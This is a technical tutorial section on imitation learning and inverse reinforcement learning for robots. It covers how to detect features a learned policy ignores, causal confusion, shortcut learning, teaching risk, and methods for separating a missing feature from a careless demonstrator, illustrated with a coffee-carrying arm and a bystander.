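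### Assumptions and how to check them

Few projects need every assumption in this table. An engineer with a trusted feature list can skip the test for two environments, and one who only wants to copy behaviour in the same kitchen can ignore the size of the weights.

| Assumption | Benefit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | Excludes the zero reward, and makes choice frequencies informative about how much a feature matters | Compare the fitted model with random choice; have the demonstrator repeat the same task and see whether mistakes are rarer when more is at stake |
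| β has a known value | Gives the weights a size, so that different people are comparable | Measure consistency on a task with a known reward; otherwise report only ratios |
| A feature's count depends on the route as well as the endpoints | Prevents shaping from hiding its weight | Compute the count for several paths with the same start and finish |
| Features vary separately | Gives each feature its own weight | Compute the rank and singular values of the matrix of feature differences |
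| The feature list is complete | Makes the weights identifiable from far fewer comparisons, even with a wandering bystander | Add layouts that break up correlated features, and look for choices that no weights can fit |
| The same reward applies in two sufficiently different environments | Identifies a reward without a feature list, up to a constant | Test whether the rank reaches 2\|S\| − 1, with a margin for errors in the dynamics |
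| The true reward is simple | Narrows down the rewards that fit | See whether equally simple rewards disagree about a new layout |
| The demonstrator's mistakes follow a known pattern | Separates what they want from what they get wrong | Watch them on a task with a known goal, or ask about particular choices; behaviour on the original task cannot settle it |
| The recording covers every common cause of the action and the outcome | Allows a clone to match the demonstrator's results | Draw the causal graph with the demonstrator, and ask about cases where identical records led to different actions |

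## Testing which features the policy itself ignores

Demonstrations often fit several explanations of what a person wants. The learned policy is easier to study because an engineer can run it in any situation as often as necessary and record what it does. Testing which features the policy ignores is therefore a useful first step before forming theories about the demonstrator.

### Changing one feature at a time

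The basic test is to change one feature of a situation, keep everything else the same, and compare the policy's response with the demonstrator's. Suppose a bystander's chair stands 80 cm from the arm's usual path. An engineer moves the chair to 30 cm from that path and runs the arm again, and the path shifts by 1 cm. When the demonstrator guides the arm through the same two scenes, the path shifts by 25 cm. Distance to the bystander is then a missing feature, whatever the cause.

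The engineer needs to know how the person responds as well as how the policy does, because a robot arm should ignore most things, such as the colour of the bystander's jumper.

| | Policy changes its path | Policy keeps its path |
|---|---|---|
| Person changes the path | Compare the size and direction of the two changes | Missing feature |
| Person keeps the path | The policy relies on something irrelevant, perhaps a stand-in | No sign of a problem |

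Changing one feature can inadvertently change another. Moving the cup away from the bystander may bring it nearer the laptop, so the engineer should move the bystander instead. The change also has to be within the range where the feature affects behaviour, since people don't usually adjust for a bystander who moves from four metres away to three. Many policies choose actions partly at random, so the engineer should run each scene several times and check that the difference in behaviour is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

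An engineer can change one number in a policy's input without switching on the robot, but if the policy takes camera images, someone has to rearrange the room or edit the images. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a generative image editor to change one factor at a time, for example by adding a person beside the table. They predicted the policy's success rate after each change and checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real hardware. Across twelve conditions, the predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another.

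In one of their examples, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut a pick-and-place policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, but a person standing closer than in training made almost no difference. The second result is good if the only goal is to put the object in the right place, but a policy that ignored the person would score just as well, so checking the bystander's safety also requires measuring the robot's path. The prediction method can miss the same problem because it flags an edited image when the policy's internal representation of it is unlike those of familiar images, and a policy that ignores people may represent the original and edited images almost identically. Giving the policy both images and comparing its actions is a better way to find a missing feature.

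### Why a good fit proves little

It is tempting to skip all this when the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions accurately. A short derivation in *APT* (2026) shows why that would be a mistake. It concerns vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction, a for the action, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Then

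H(a|v) − H(a|v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ|v).

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If each scene in the training data nearly always comes with the same instruction, that uncertainty is tiny, and a policy that ignores the instruction can have almost the lowest possible training loss.

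The same argument applies to the bystander. Suppose the laptop and the bystander can each be on the left or the right, and they are on the same side in 99% of the recorded instants. Knowing the laptop's side then leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the bystander's. So a policy that never uses the bystander's position can predict the demonstrator's actions with an average log loss within 0.08 bits of the best possible, even on held-out recordings from the same afternoon.

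Policies can do surprisingly well without an input that seems essential. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues tested trained policies without instructions on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The average success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned open-source model, fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%. It fell to 10% on the one group of tasks that all share a scene, where only the instruction identifies the task. On the other groups, a policy could do well largely by recognising the scene.

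### Causal confusion

A cloned policy can also rely on a consequence of the person's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

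An invented example shows why a network might make this mistake. In a recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes once, for 20 frames, and the brake light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two frames, one when braking starts and one when it stops, so it is 99.8% accurate. A network that learned to recognise pedestrians would struggle to do better. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light only comes on after the car brakes.

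Extra inputs are usually harmless if the test data resemble the training data, but in imitation learning the policy's own actions produce its later inputs. When a person drives, the brake light is a useful input because it reflects decisions that depend on pedestrians. That correlation disappears once the policy drives, because the light then reflects only the policy's own decisions.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games, using demonstrations from trained agents rather than people. They added the previous action to the policy's input, and in the games they drew it as a number on the screen. The network and demonstrations were otherwise the same, but policies with this input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted the expert's held-out moves better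 but scored fewer points. They also cite a driving simulator study by Wang and colleagues, in which policies that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than policies that couldn't. But when driving in the simulator, the policies that saw past positions covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Statistics on the recordings do not reliably separate causes from by-products. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the two variables that caused the expert's actions carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about those actions. The previous action, which was not a cause, carried 0.654 bits. A standard correction measures how much information each variable adds once the preceding state and action are known. With this correction, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, and the previous action had the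 highest. The correction fails because the preceding state and action determine the car's current state, so the current state adds no information.

#### Choosing among causal graphs by intervention

De Haan and colleagues therefore recommend experiments. They treat each input variable as either a cause of the expert's action or not. With n variables there are 2ⁿ such causal graphs, or about a billion for 30 variables, so it would be hopeless to train a policy for each. Instead they train a single network to cover all of them. For every training example, they draw a random list G of ones and zeros, multiply the inputs by it so that the switched-off variables become zero, and give the network the list as well:

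π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

After training, an engineer can pick any list of variables and get a policy that uses only those. Many of these policies fit the demonstrations about equally well, so the engineer needs another way to choose between them.

One option is to run the candidate policies. The algorithm picks a list of variables, lets the corresponding policy act for an episode, and records the total reward. It then uses linear regression to score each variable by how much switching it on helps, and favours high-scoring variables in later episodes. This reduces a billion unknowns to 30, but it assumes that each variable helps or hurts independently of the others.

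The other option is for the algorithm to find the states where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. It then favours the variables whose policies agree with the answers. In the coffee task, it would show the expert a scene with the bystander far from the laptop.

Running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A rival method that trains the imitator until its trajectories resemble the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. In Pong and the driving game UpNDown, running the policies led to one that matched a policy that had never seen the misleading number. Querying the expert also identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than the standard approach of repeatedly asking the expert to correct the policy. It did not work on the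 Atari games, perhaps because policies that agree more with the expert don't always score more points.

The reward version is risky for finding a missing feature because it depends on how someone scores the episodes. A score that counts only delivered cups can select a policy that ignores the bystander. Expert queries avoid this problem because the demonstrator's answers can reflect concerns that the score leaves out. Neither version can switch on a variable that the equipment didn't record.

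The method also needs each input to measure one thing. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 roughly independent numbers. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's three variables together, the reward after the same number of expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes the earlier experiments for adding the misleading variable by hand and the method for needing access to the environment. It focuses on policies that copy their own previous action and corrects them using recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary only the starting state and use no expert queries or rewards. They prove that, under certain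 assumptions, their method never removes a variable that influences the expert. It may keep an irrelevant variable, but that is the safer error when the variable might be a person's position. They tested the method on two simple control systems.

#### Whether a longer memory still hurts

The 2019 result led many engineers to give robots only the latest one or two images, but newer evidence suggests this was too cautious. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that recent policies often have the opposite fault of using past actions too little. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies and found that a long history usually does little harm if the network suits it and there is enough data. With half the usual number of demonstrations,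 though, a long history still reduced success on several tasks.

Causal confusion still occurs, and it is most likely when data are scarce. In one task from *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a robot types a seven-digit password and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. Training the network to predict that number as well improved its predictions on the experts' recordings. On the robot's own attempts, however, the accuracy of those predictions fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. *BPP* attributes these drops to the demonstrations, which cover too few of the histories that a robot produces when it makes mistakes. Ten demonstrations in a kitchen would cover even fewer of those histories.

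### Shortcuts in recent robot policies

Researchers now more often call the problem shortcut learning. A shortcut is a stand-in feature that is easier for the policy to use than the real one. Very large datasets have not eliminated shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, three of the models consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different laboratory's part of the collection.

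They trace the problem to the way laboratories collect data. Each one records a few tasks in a few similar scenes, so the scene gives away the task. For two batches of data with nothing in common, they prove that the normalised mutual information between the relevant and irrelevant features is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of both features within each batch. Suppose one batch always has the laptop and the bystander on the left, and the other always has them on the right. Then C is 0 and the result is 1, so the two features are interchangeable. If each feature instead takes four equally likely positions within each batch, independently of the other, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. It reaches zero only when the batches overlap.

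Xing's team also tested this on a real arm. They trained a policy on one object filmed from one viewpoint and another object filmed from a second viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often performed the task it had learned from the viewpoint it was shown. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated this shortcut. Variety alone was not enough, since in simulation, increasing the viewpoints from two to ten reduced success to zero when each task had its own viewpoint. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their work shows that shortcuts exist but doesn't identify which ones a policy uses when it learns from a huge mixed dataset.

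#### Tests that set two cues against each other

To find out which shortcut a policy uses, researchers create scenes in which the possible cues point to different actions. Fang and colleagues gave policies new instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5, a leading robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the scene's usual task in 65.6%. In one group of tasks, removing the usual object raised the average success rate of three policies from 20% to 40%.

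Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* why a single change may not be enough. When they swapped the requested object with another one, five of six policies almost always reached for its old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object itself in 42 of 200 attempts. The policies might have remembered the scene's usual task or where an object of that name usually stands. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also kept the scene and changed the request. Three policies went for the scene's usual target, which means they were largely ignoring the instruction. The other three, including π0.5, usually went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. They used the instruction but not the object's position.

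They then examined the internal workings of π0.5. When they moved an object, the network's attention from the object's name shifted to the new location, even though the arm usually went to the old one. Blocking the route by which the instruction affects image processing reduced successful reaches from 29 in 200 (a stricter count than the earlier 42) to none. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised them to 64. The network was using the object's position, but a memorised location usually overrode it. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, with 199 successful reaches in 200, so an ordinary test would have missed the conflict.

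Finding the bystander's position inside a network does not show that the arm will avoid the bystander. But a policy that already represents the position may need less repair. Zhang and colleagues strengthened one route and weakened the other without retraining, and success with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Measuring each stage of a task separately also helps. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, trained a simulated arm to put an object in a container, and it succeeded 99.7% of the time in uncluttered scenes. Adding three other objects of the target's colour cut successful picking to 39.2%, but once the arm had picked up the right object, it nearly always lifted and placed it correctly. Adding two containers of the same shape as the right one left successful picking at 97.5% but cut successful placing to 33.9%. The arm seemed to choose objects by colour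 and containers by shape, though this may be true only of the items they used. In the coffee task, an arm might keep its distance from the bystander while reaching for the cup but ignore them while carrying it.

Looking for patterns in a policy's failures is a poor substitute for these tests. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls books from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In training, each movement usually appeared with a particular background colour. A method that compared successful and failed runs attributed the failures to the book on top, but the white background caused them. Another method identified the demonstrations that led to the failures, and rebalancing the data based on its results gave a success rate of 84%.

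#### What has improved

Policies now cope much better with one irrelevant change at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven factors separately, including the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's starting position. OpenVLA-OFT scored 31.9% when the starting position changed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for a newer policy on the same test, but also reports that new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. For viewpoints, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reduces shortcuts by changing the representation the policy learns, rather than only varying the data.

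High scores on such tests show only that a policy keeps working when something irrelevant changes. A policy that ignores instructions will do very well on a test that rewords them, and one that ignores people will do very well on a test that treats people as distractions. To find a missing feature, an engineer also needs to test changes that should make the policy act differently.

### Asking the person about the smallest change

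Often nobody knows which feature to change. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) search for the feature automatically and then ask the person what it means. In their example, a household robot crashes when told to fetch a glass mug because it trained only on ceramic and metal ones.

1. The robot attempts the task and the user says that it failed.
2. The user gives one demonstration in the same scene.
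3. A program edits the scene, changing colours and shapes or adding and removing objects, and runs the policy on each edited version. It looks for the fewest edits that make every one of the policy's actions fall within a set distance of the user's. Here, changing the glass mug to a ceramic one is enough.
4. The user sees the failed attempt beside the successful one and says whether the edited property should matter.
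5. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with many different values of that property and retrains the policy on the copies. If it should, the program doesn't make the copies.

The method directly finds features that the policy wrongly depends on, but it can also reveal a missing one. Suppose the arm passes close to the bystander and the demonstrator shows it a wider path. If the policy ignores people, no edit to the bystander will produce that path, but moving the laptop to where the bystander sits might. When asked whether the path should depend on the laptop being there, the demonstrator can reply that the arm should be avoiding the person.

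Peng and colleagues first checked whether people could manage without this help. In a pilot with five participants, nobody identified the relevant properties of a simulated tabletop task better than chance. Two listed too many, because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few, because they didn't imagine how the scene might change. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, for example, these three chose the target's colour but not its shape, forgetting that it might not always be a pan.

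In the main study, 20 participants each did 12 tasks across three simulated environments, giving 240 responses. They watched the robot fail and tried to name the cause, with and without the edited version. They were significantly more accurate with the edited version in all three environments, and improved most in the tabletop one, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours. Peng's team call the study between-subject, but they describe participants answering first without the edited version and then with it. If participants did answer twice, some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

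When the edited property mattered to the goal, participants correctly rejected the edit 79% of the time. That is encouraging, but the remaining 21% are a concern because accepting such an edit teaches the policy to ignore something important, which creates a missing feature with the user's apparent approval. The experimenters also assigned the goals, and people may answer differently about their own kitchens.

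The method needs an image editor or simulator that can make each change convincingly, and a list of properties to try. The robot trials with edited images suggest that image editors have improved a great deal since 2023. The list is the harder requirement, because if it contains only the colours and shapes of objects, the program will never propose the bystander's position. The study's search was exhaustive and used privileged information about the order of the objects, which wouldn't be available in a real kitchen. The study also generated its edited versions from ideal demonstrations rather than the participants' own, so it doesn't show how well the search works on clumsy demonstrations.

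### What a blind spot can cost

Once a test has exposed a missing feature, the engineer will want to know how much harm it could do. For linear rewards, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this with a number called the teaching risk. Write w* for the person's true weights, scaled to length 1, and A for the matrix that turns the full list of features into what the learner observes. The teaching risk is

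ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Here v is a difference between the feature counts of two policies, and the learner cannot detect it when Av = 0. The risk is therefore the largest change in true reward that an undetectable difference of length 1 can produce.

Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for keeping the cup low over the table and 0.6 for distance to the person. The weight vector has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The learner sees only the table feature, so A = (1, 0), and any difference it cannot detect has the form (0, t), with t between −1 and 1. The reward in that difference is 0.6t, which is at most 0.6, so the teaching risk is 0.6.

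If the learner matches everything it can see, its loss is at most the risk times the distance between the two lists of feature counts:

|w*·(μ_T − μ_L)| ≤ ρ ‖μ_T − μ_L‖,

where μ_T belongs to the teacher and μ_L to the learner. Say both have the same table count, but the teacher's count for distance to the person is 4.0 and the learner's is 3.0. The learner loses 0.6, exactly the bound, while its imitation looks perfect on the only feature it can check.

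A learner will usually match the visible features only approximately. If its error on them is less than ε, then

loss < ε/σ(A) + ρ · diam,

where diam is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a difference that lies entirely in what the learner can see. In this example σ(A) is 1. If table counts can differ by up to 4 and person counts by up to 3, diam is at most 5. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.1. The true worst case is lower, at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.88. Haug and colleagues found the same in simulated grids, where learners often did well despite a fairly high risk. Their results became more consistent as the risk fell.

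The risk depends more on what information the learner receives than on how many features it has. A learner that receives only the sum of the two features gets a single number, and it misses only differences in which one feature rises as much as the other falls. Its risk is (0.8 − 0.6)/√2, or about 0.14, compared with 0.8 for a learner that receives the person feature but not the table feature.

A high risk can also make perfect demonstrations a bad idea. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An ideal teacher goes right and alternates between the two best cells, averaging 0.75 per step. The learner can match everything it sees by going left instead, which averages −0.75. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner averages −0.25 at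 worst.

They suggest lowering the risk by giving the learner new features, such as an extra sensor, starting with whichever reduces it most. In their grids, this worked consistently better than choosing features at random, and nearly as well as simulating the learner's performance with every possible addition. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, which an engineer with a missing feature doesn't have, so the practical option is to try a range of values. When the learner sees every feature but one, the risk is the size of the hidden feature's weight. If distance to the person had a true weight of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the risk would be 0.1.

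## Telling a missing feature from a careless demonstrator

In the hospital example from Benac and colleagues, doctors correctly give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. The dataset omits blood pressure, so ordinary IRL counts every choice of A as a mistake. With β = 1, its best fit sets the reward for B higher than the reward for A by log 3 (about 1.1), which predicts B for 75% of patients.

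At a second hypothetical hospital, B is better for every patient, but the doctors pick A by accident one time in four. Its dataset looks exactly like the first hospital's. A policy that gives everyone B would correct every mistake at the second hospital but mistreat a quarter of the patients at the first.

*Modeling of Usual Care* describes a similar case with real emergency patients. It models when doctors start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in people with sepsis. A quarter of the patients who received the drugs got them earlier than the model predicted, mostly before any documented intravenous fluid. Either staff had documented a burst of rapid treatment imprecisely, or the doctors were responding to cues that nobody wrote down. Other patients crossed the model's threshold and then waited an hour or more for the drugs, which might reflect a deliberate preference for fluids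 or just inertia.

One method for addressing this ambiguity measures how poorly the listed features explain a person's actions. A second method assumes that the person acted sensibly and measures how much information would have to be missing from the recording to explain those actions.

### Situational confidence

The rationality coefficient β normally describes the person. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues instead use β to measure how well the robot's feature list accounts for the person's behaviour, and they call it situational confidence. They took the idea from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), where a robot estimates β by comparing a person's movements with its predictions.

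In an invented example, five routes cross a kitchen, with counts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for distance to the laptop. That distance is the only feature on the robot's list, and its weight is 1. The probability of a route then depends on β as follows:

| Demonstrated route | β near 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop count of 5 | 20% | 43% | 95% |
| Laptop count of 4 | 20% | 26% | 5% |
| Laptop count of 3 | 20% | 16% | 0.2% |

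A large β fits a person who takes the best route, and a moderate β fits one who takes the second best. If the person takes the middle route, no β fits better than random choice. Changing the weight to −1 doesn't help, because it reverses the ranking and leaves that route in the middle. The person may have been steering round a bystander, but the robot has no feature for that.

With several features, the robot has to consider many sets of weights at once. It maintains a joint posterior, which is a probability for every combination of weights and β after seeing the demonstrations:

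b(w, β | τ) ∝ b(w, β) · exp(β w·φ(τ)) / Σᵢ exp(β w·φ(τᵢ)).

The first factor on the right is the probability before the demonstration, and the sum runs over alternative trajectories. The weights must have length 1, because a low β means nothing unless the size of the weights is fixed. (Bobu and colleagues write costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign.) The procedure is:

1. Draw random unit-length weights, plan the best trajectory for each, and collect 1,500 trajectories to stand in for everything the arm could have done.
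2. Set up a grid of hypotheses. Each of three features gets a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, which leaves 19 distinct sets after scaling to length 1, and β takes nine values from 0.01 to 100.
3. Start with equal probability on all 171 combinations and update them with the formula after each demonstration.
4. For each of the 19 sets of weights, find the most probable β. If all 19 values fall below a threshold, raise a flag.

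A low β for one set of weights shows only that those weights are wrong, so the flag is raised only when β is low for every set. Because the grid contains no negative weights, a demonstrator who wanted the opposite of a listed feature could set off the flag even though that feature isn't missing.

Bobu and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical justification for how they sample trajectories, and the choice of alternatives can change the answer. Suppose the comparison set for the kitchen also contained 95 routes that pass straight over the keyboard, each with a laptop count of 0. The middle route would then have a 1% probability under random choice and about 6% at β = 1, so the same demonstration would look fairly well explained. An engineer therefore can't reuse a threshold in a new scene without checking it. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated trajectories.

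#### Perfect, noisy and unexplainable demonstrations

In their examples, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table, and the robot's three features are efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. They first gave the robot a computer-generated trajectory that was optimal for keeping the cup near the table. The posterior concentrated on the correct weights and the highest β. A real person's demonstration of the same preference also put the most probability on the correct weights, but with a lower β and a lower peak. The third trajectory was optimal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot lacked. Its posterior spread almost evenly over all 19 sets of weights at the lowest values of β.

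So the posterior can distinguish a missing feature from moderate noise. Noise lowers β but leaves one set of weights more probable than the others, whereas here none was.

The separation disappears when the person is careless enough. The likelihood of a group of demonstrations depends only on their number and their total feature counts. In the kitchen, the laptop counts add up to 30 whether one person takes the middle route ten times or another takes each of the five routes twice. Every combination of weights and β gives the two groups the same probability, so the posteriors are identical, even though the first person is plainly following a rule and the second might as well be choosing at random. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their method can't distinguish a wrong feature list from a wrong model of human error.

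#### Twelve people and a robot arm

They then asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, across a laptop. The robot's list stayed the same while the instructions changed.

When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations each gave high confidence in the correct weights. The best one had its peak at β = 100. Combining all 12 lowered the peak to about 1 because two people came too close to the laptop, but the weights were still correct. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, no set of weights stood out and β was low, both for a single demonstration and for all 12 combined.

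Low confidence can fail to flag a missing feature when a listed feature explains the same demonstration. In a third setup, people again protected their own bodies, but from a different starting position, and some of their paths also avoided the laptop. From one of those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low when it learned from one of those. Using all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence was also low, with a slight preference for the laptop explanation. Varied demonstrations can therefore reveal that the listed feature is the wrong explanation, but a person teaching a robot at home might repeat the path that hides this.

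A badly defined feature can cause the opposite error. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every instant, so the optimal path dropped steeply to the tabletop and then slid along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Although the robot had a feature for this preference, a single demonstration did not clearly identify it, and the robot needed all 12 to recover the correct weights with reasonable confidence. If a robot with a "table" feature cannot explain a demonstration, the engineer should check how it measures that feature before looking for another.

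Bobu's team assessed these results mainly by inspecting the posteriors, so the study doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for the flag. It also uses a single β for all the features, whereas *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own.

#### Corrections during the task

People also correct robots by pushing them in the middle of a task. Updating the full posterior is too slow for that, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

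β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of components in a push, and λ measures how much the person minds the effort.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, with k = 2 and λ = 1. Someone pushes the arm down with a strength of 1 and sideways with a strength of 0.3. The sideways push doesn't change the height, so the wasted effort is 0.3² = 0.09 and β̂ is about 11. If the sideways strength is 3 instead, the wasted effort is 9 and β̂ is about 0.11, so the person probably wanted to change something other than the cup's height.

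The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, using earlier pushes for which the experimenters knew the answer. It then moves its weights by p times the usual amount:

new w = old w + αp[φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)],

where α is the size of a full step. A robot with a fixed β in effect sets p to 1, so a sideways push that happens to lower the cup also teaches it to keep the cup low.

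In a preliminary study with 12 new participants, β̂ was significantly higher for pushes that the features could explain. Another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, with and without the relevant feature on its list. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than fixing β did, and the weights varied less during learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning. When the feature was on the list, the two methods did not differ significantly, but a study of 12 people is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

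The improvement came from ignoring pushes, so the robot still didn't learn what the person wanted. That may be acceptable when the only problem is a cup held at the wrong angle. But if the person was pushing the arm away from a bystander, ignoring the push discards the best evidence of a missing feature. The researchers suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask when its confidence is low.

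### The smallest change that makes the expert right

Benac and colleagues begin by trusting the expert. They assume that the person acted almost optimally on everything they could see, and calculate the least missing information that would make this true. Each trajectory n gets its own list of numbers zₙ, called a perturbation, which represents whatever the recording left out. The problem is to choose the perturbations and a shared reward so as to

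minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σₙ,ₜ mismatch(aₙₜ, π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ.

Here xₙₜ is the recorded state in trajectory n at time t, aₙₜ is the action, π* is the best policy for the shared reward plus the perturbation, and ζ is the mismatch the engineer will tolerate. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. At the other extreme, the perturbations could encode every action the expert took, which would match the data perfectly without explaining it. The minimisation is meant to find much smaller perturbations.

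The size of a perturbation is meaningless unless the engineer fixes how it affects the reward. If the reward contained a term c·zₙ, halving every zₙ and doubling c would change nothing except the apparent amount of missing information. The method therefore uses

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ exp(−‖x − μₖ‖² / 2σ²) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ.

The shared reward r̄ is a neural network. The μₖ are centres scattered among the recorded states, and each zₙ,ₖ,ₐ adds or subtracts reward for action a near centre k, but only in trajectory n. The adjustment fades with distance from the centre at a rate set by σ. In the coffee task, a centre might lie just before the bystander's usual chair, and the perturbation for one demonstration might add reward there for bending left.

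The fitting has two phases. In the first, all the perturbations are zero, and the algorithm finds the shared reward that best explains the recorded behaviour. It then freezes that reward. In the second phase, it fits the perturbations, together with the centres and the network that computes the policy, by minimising the sum of four terms:

- the negative log probability of the expert's actions
- a penalty if the policy is inconsistent with planning for the perturbed reward
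- a penalty on the total size of the perturbations, counted once per trajectory
- a penalty if the policy with no perturbation drifts from its first-phase behaviour

Without the freeze and the last penalty, the algorithm could improve the fit by changing what all the trajectories share, and the perturbations would no longer measure what the recording cannot explain.

In the hospital example, suppose each patient involves one decision and the adjustment applies at full strength. Benac's team divide rewards by a temperature of 0.3 before converting them to probabilities, so the first phase gives B a reward advantage of 0.3 × log 3, or about 0.33. To raise the probability of the doctor's actual choice to 95%, the second phase needs a perturbation of 1.21 for each patient who received A and 0.55 for each who received B. The average size is 0.72.

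#### Results in three settings

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of brain tumour treatment, and records of low blood pressure in intensive care. In the navigation tasks, an agent reaches a fork and goes left or right according to information hidden from the learner, whose only input is the agent's position. The accuracies below are the share of expert actions that the policy matches. For navigation, they cover only the areas around the forks.

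| Setting | Accuracy, shared reward | Accuracy with perturbations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one fork | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation: two forks, one hidden bit for both | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two forks, a hidden bit for each | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour: all variables except quiescent tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour: quiescent tissue, damaged tissue and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
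| Tumour: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The perturbations were concentrated near the forks, and elsewhere the shared reward alone matched almost every action. They fell into two groups when there was one hidden bit and four when there were two. The most persuasive comparison is between the two tasks with two forks. Ordinary IRL did equally badly on both, but the perturbations were more than twice as large when the second fork depended on a separate piece of information. Because each perturbation is counted only once per trajectory, a fact that explains several decisions adds little more to the penalty than a fact that explains one.

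In the tumour simulator, the expert makes 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. When only the time was recorded, ordinary IRL did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed large perturbations near those months. An engineer could use the same output to find when in a coffee delivery the demonstrator was responding to something unrecorded, then check what was nearby.

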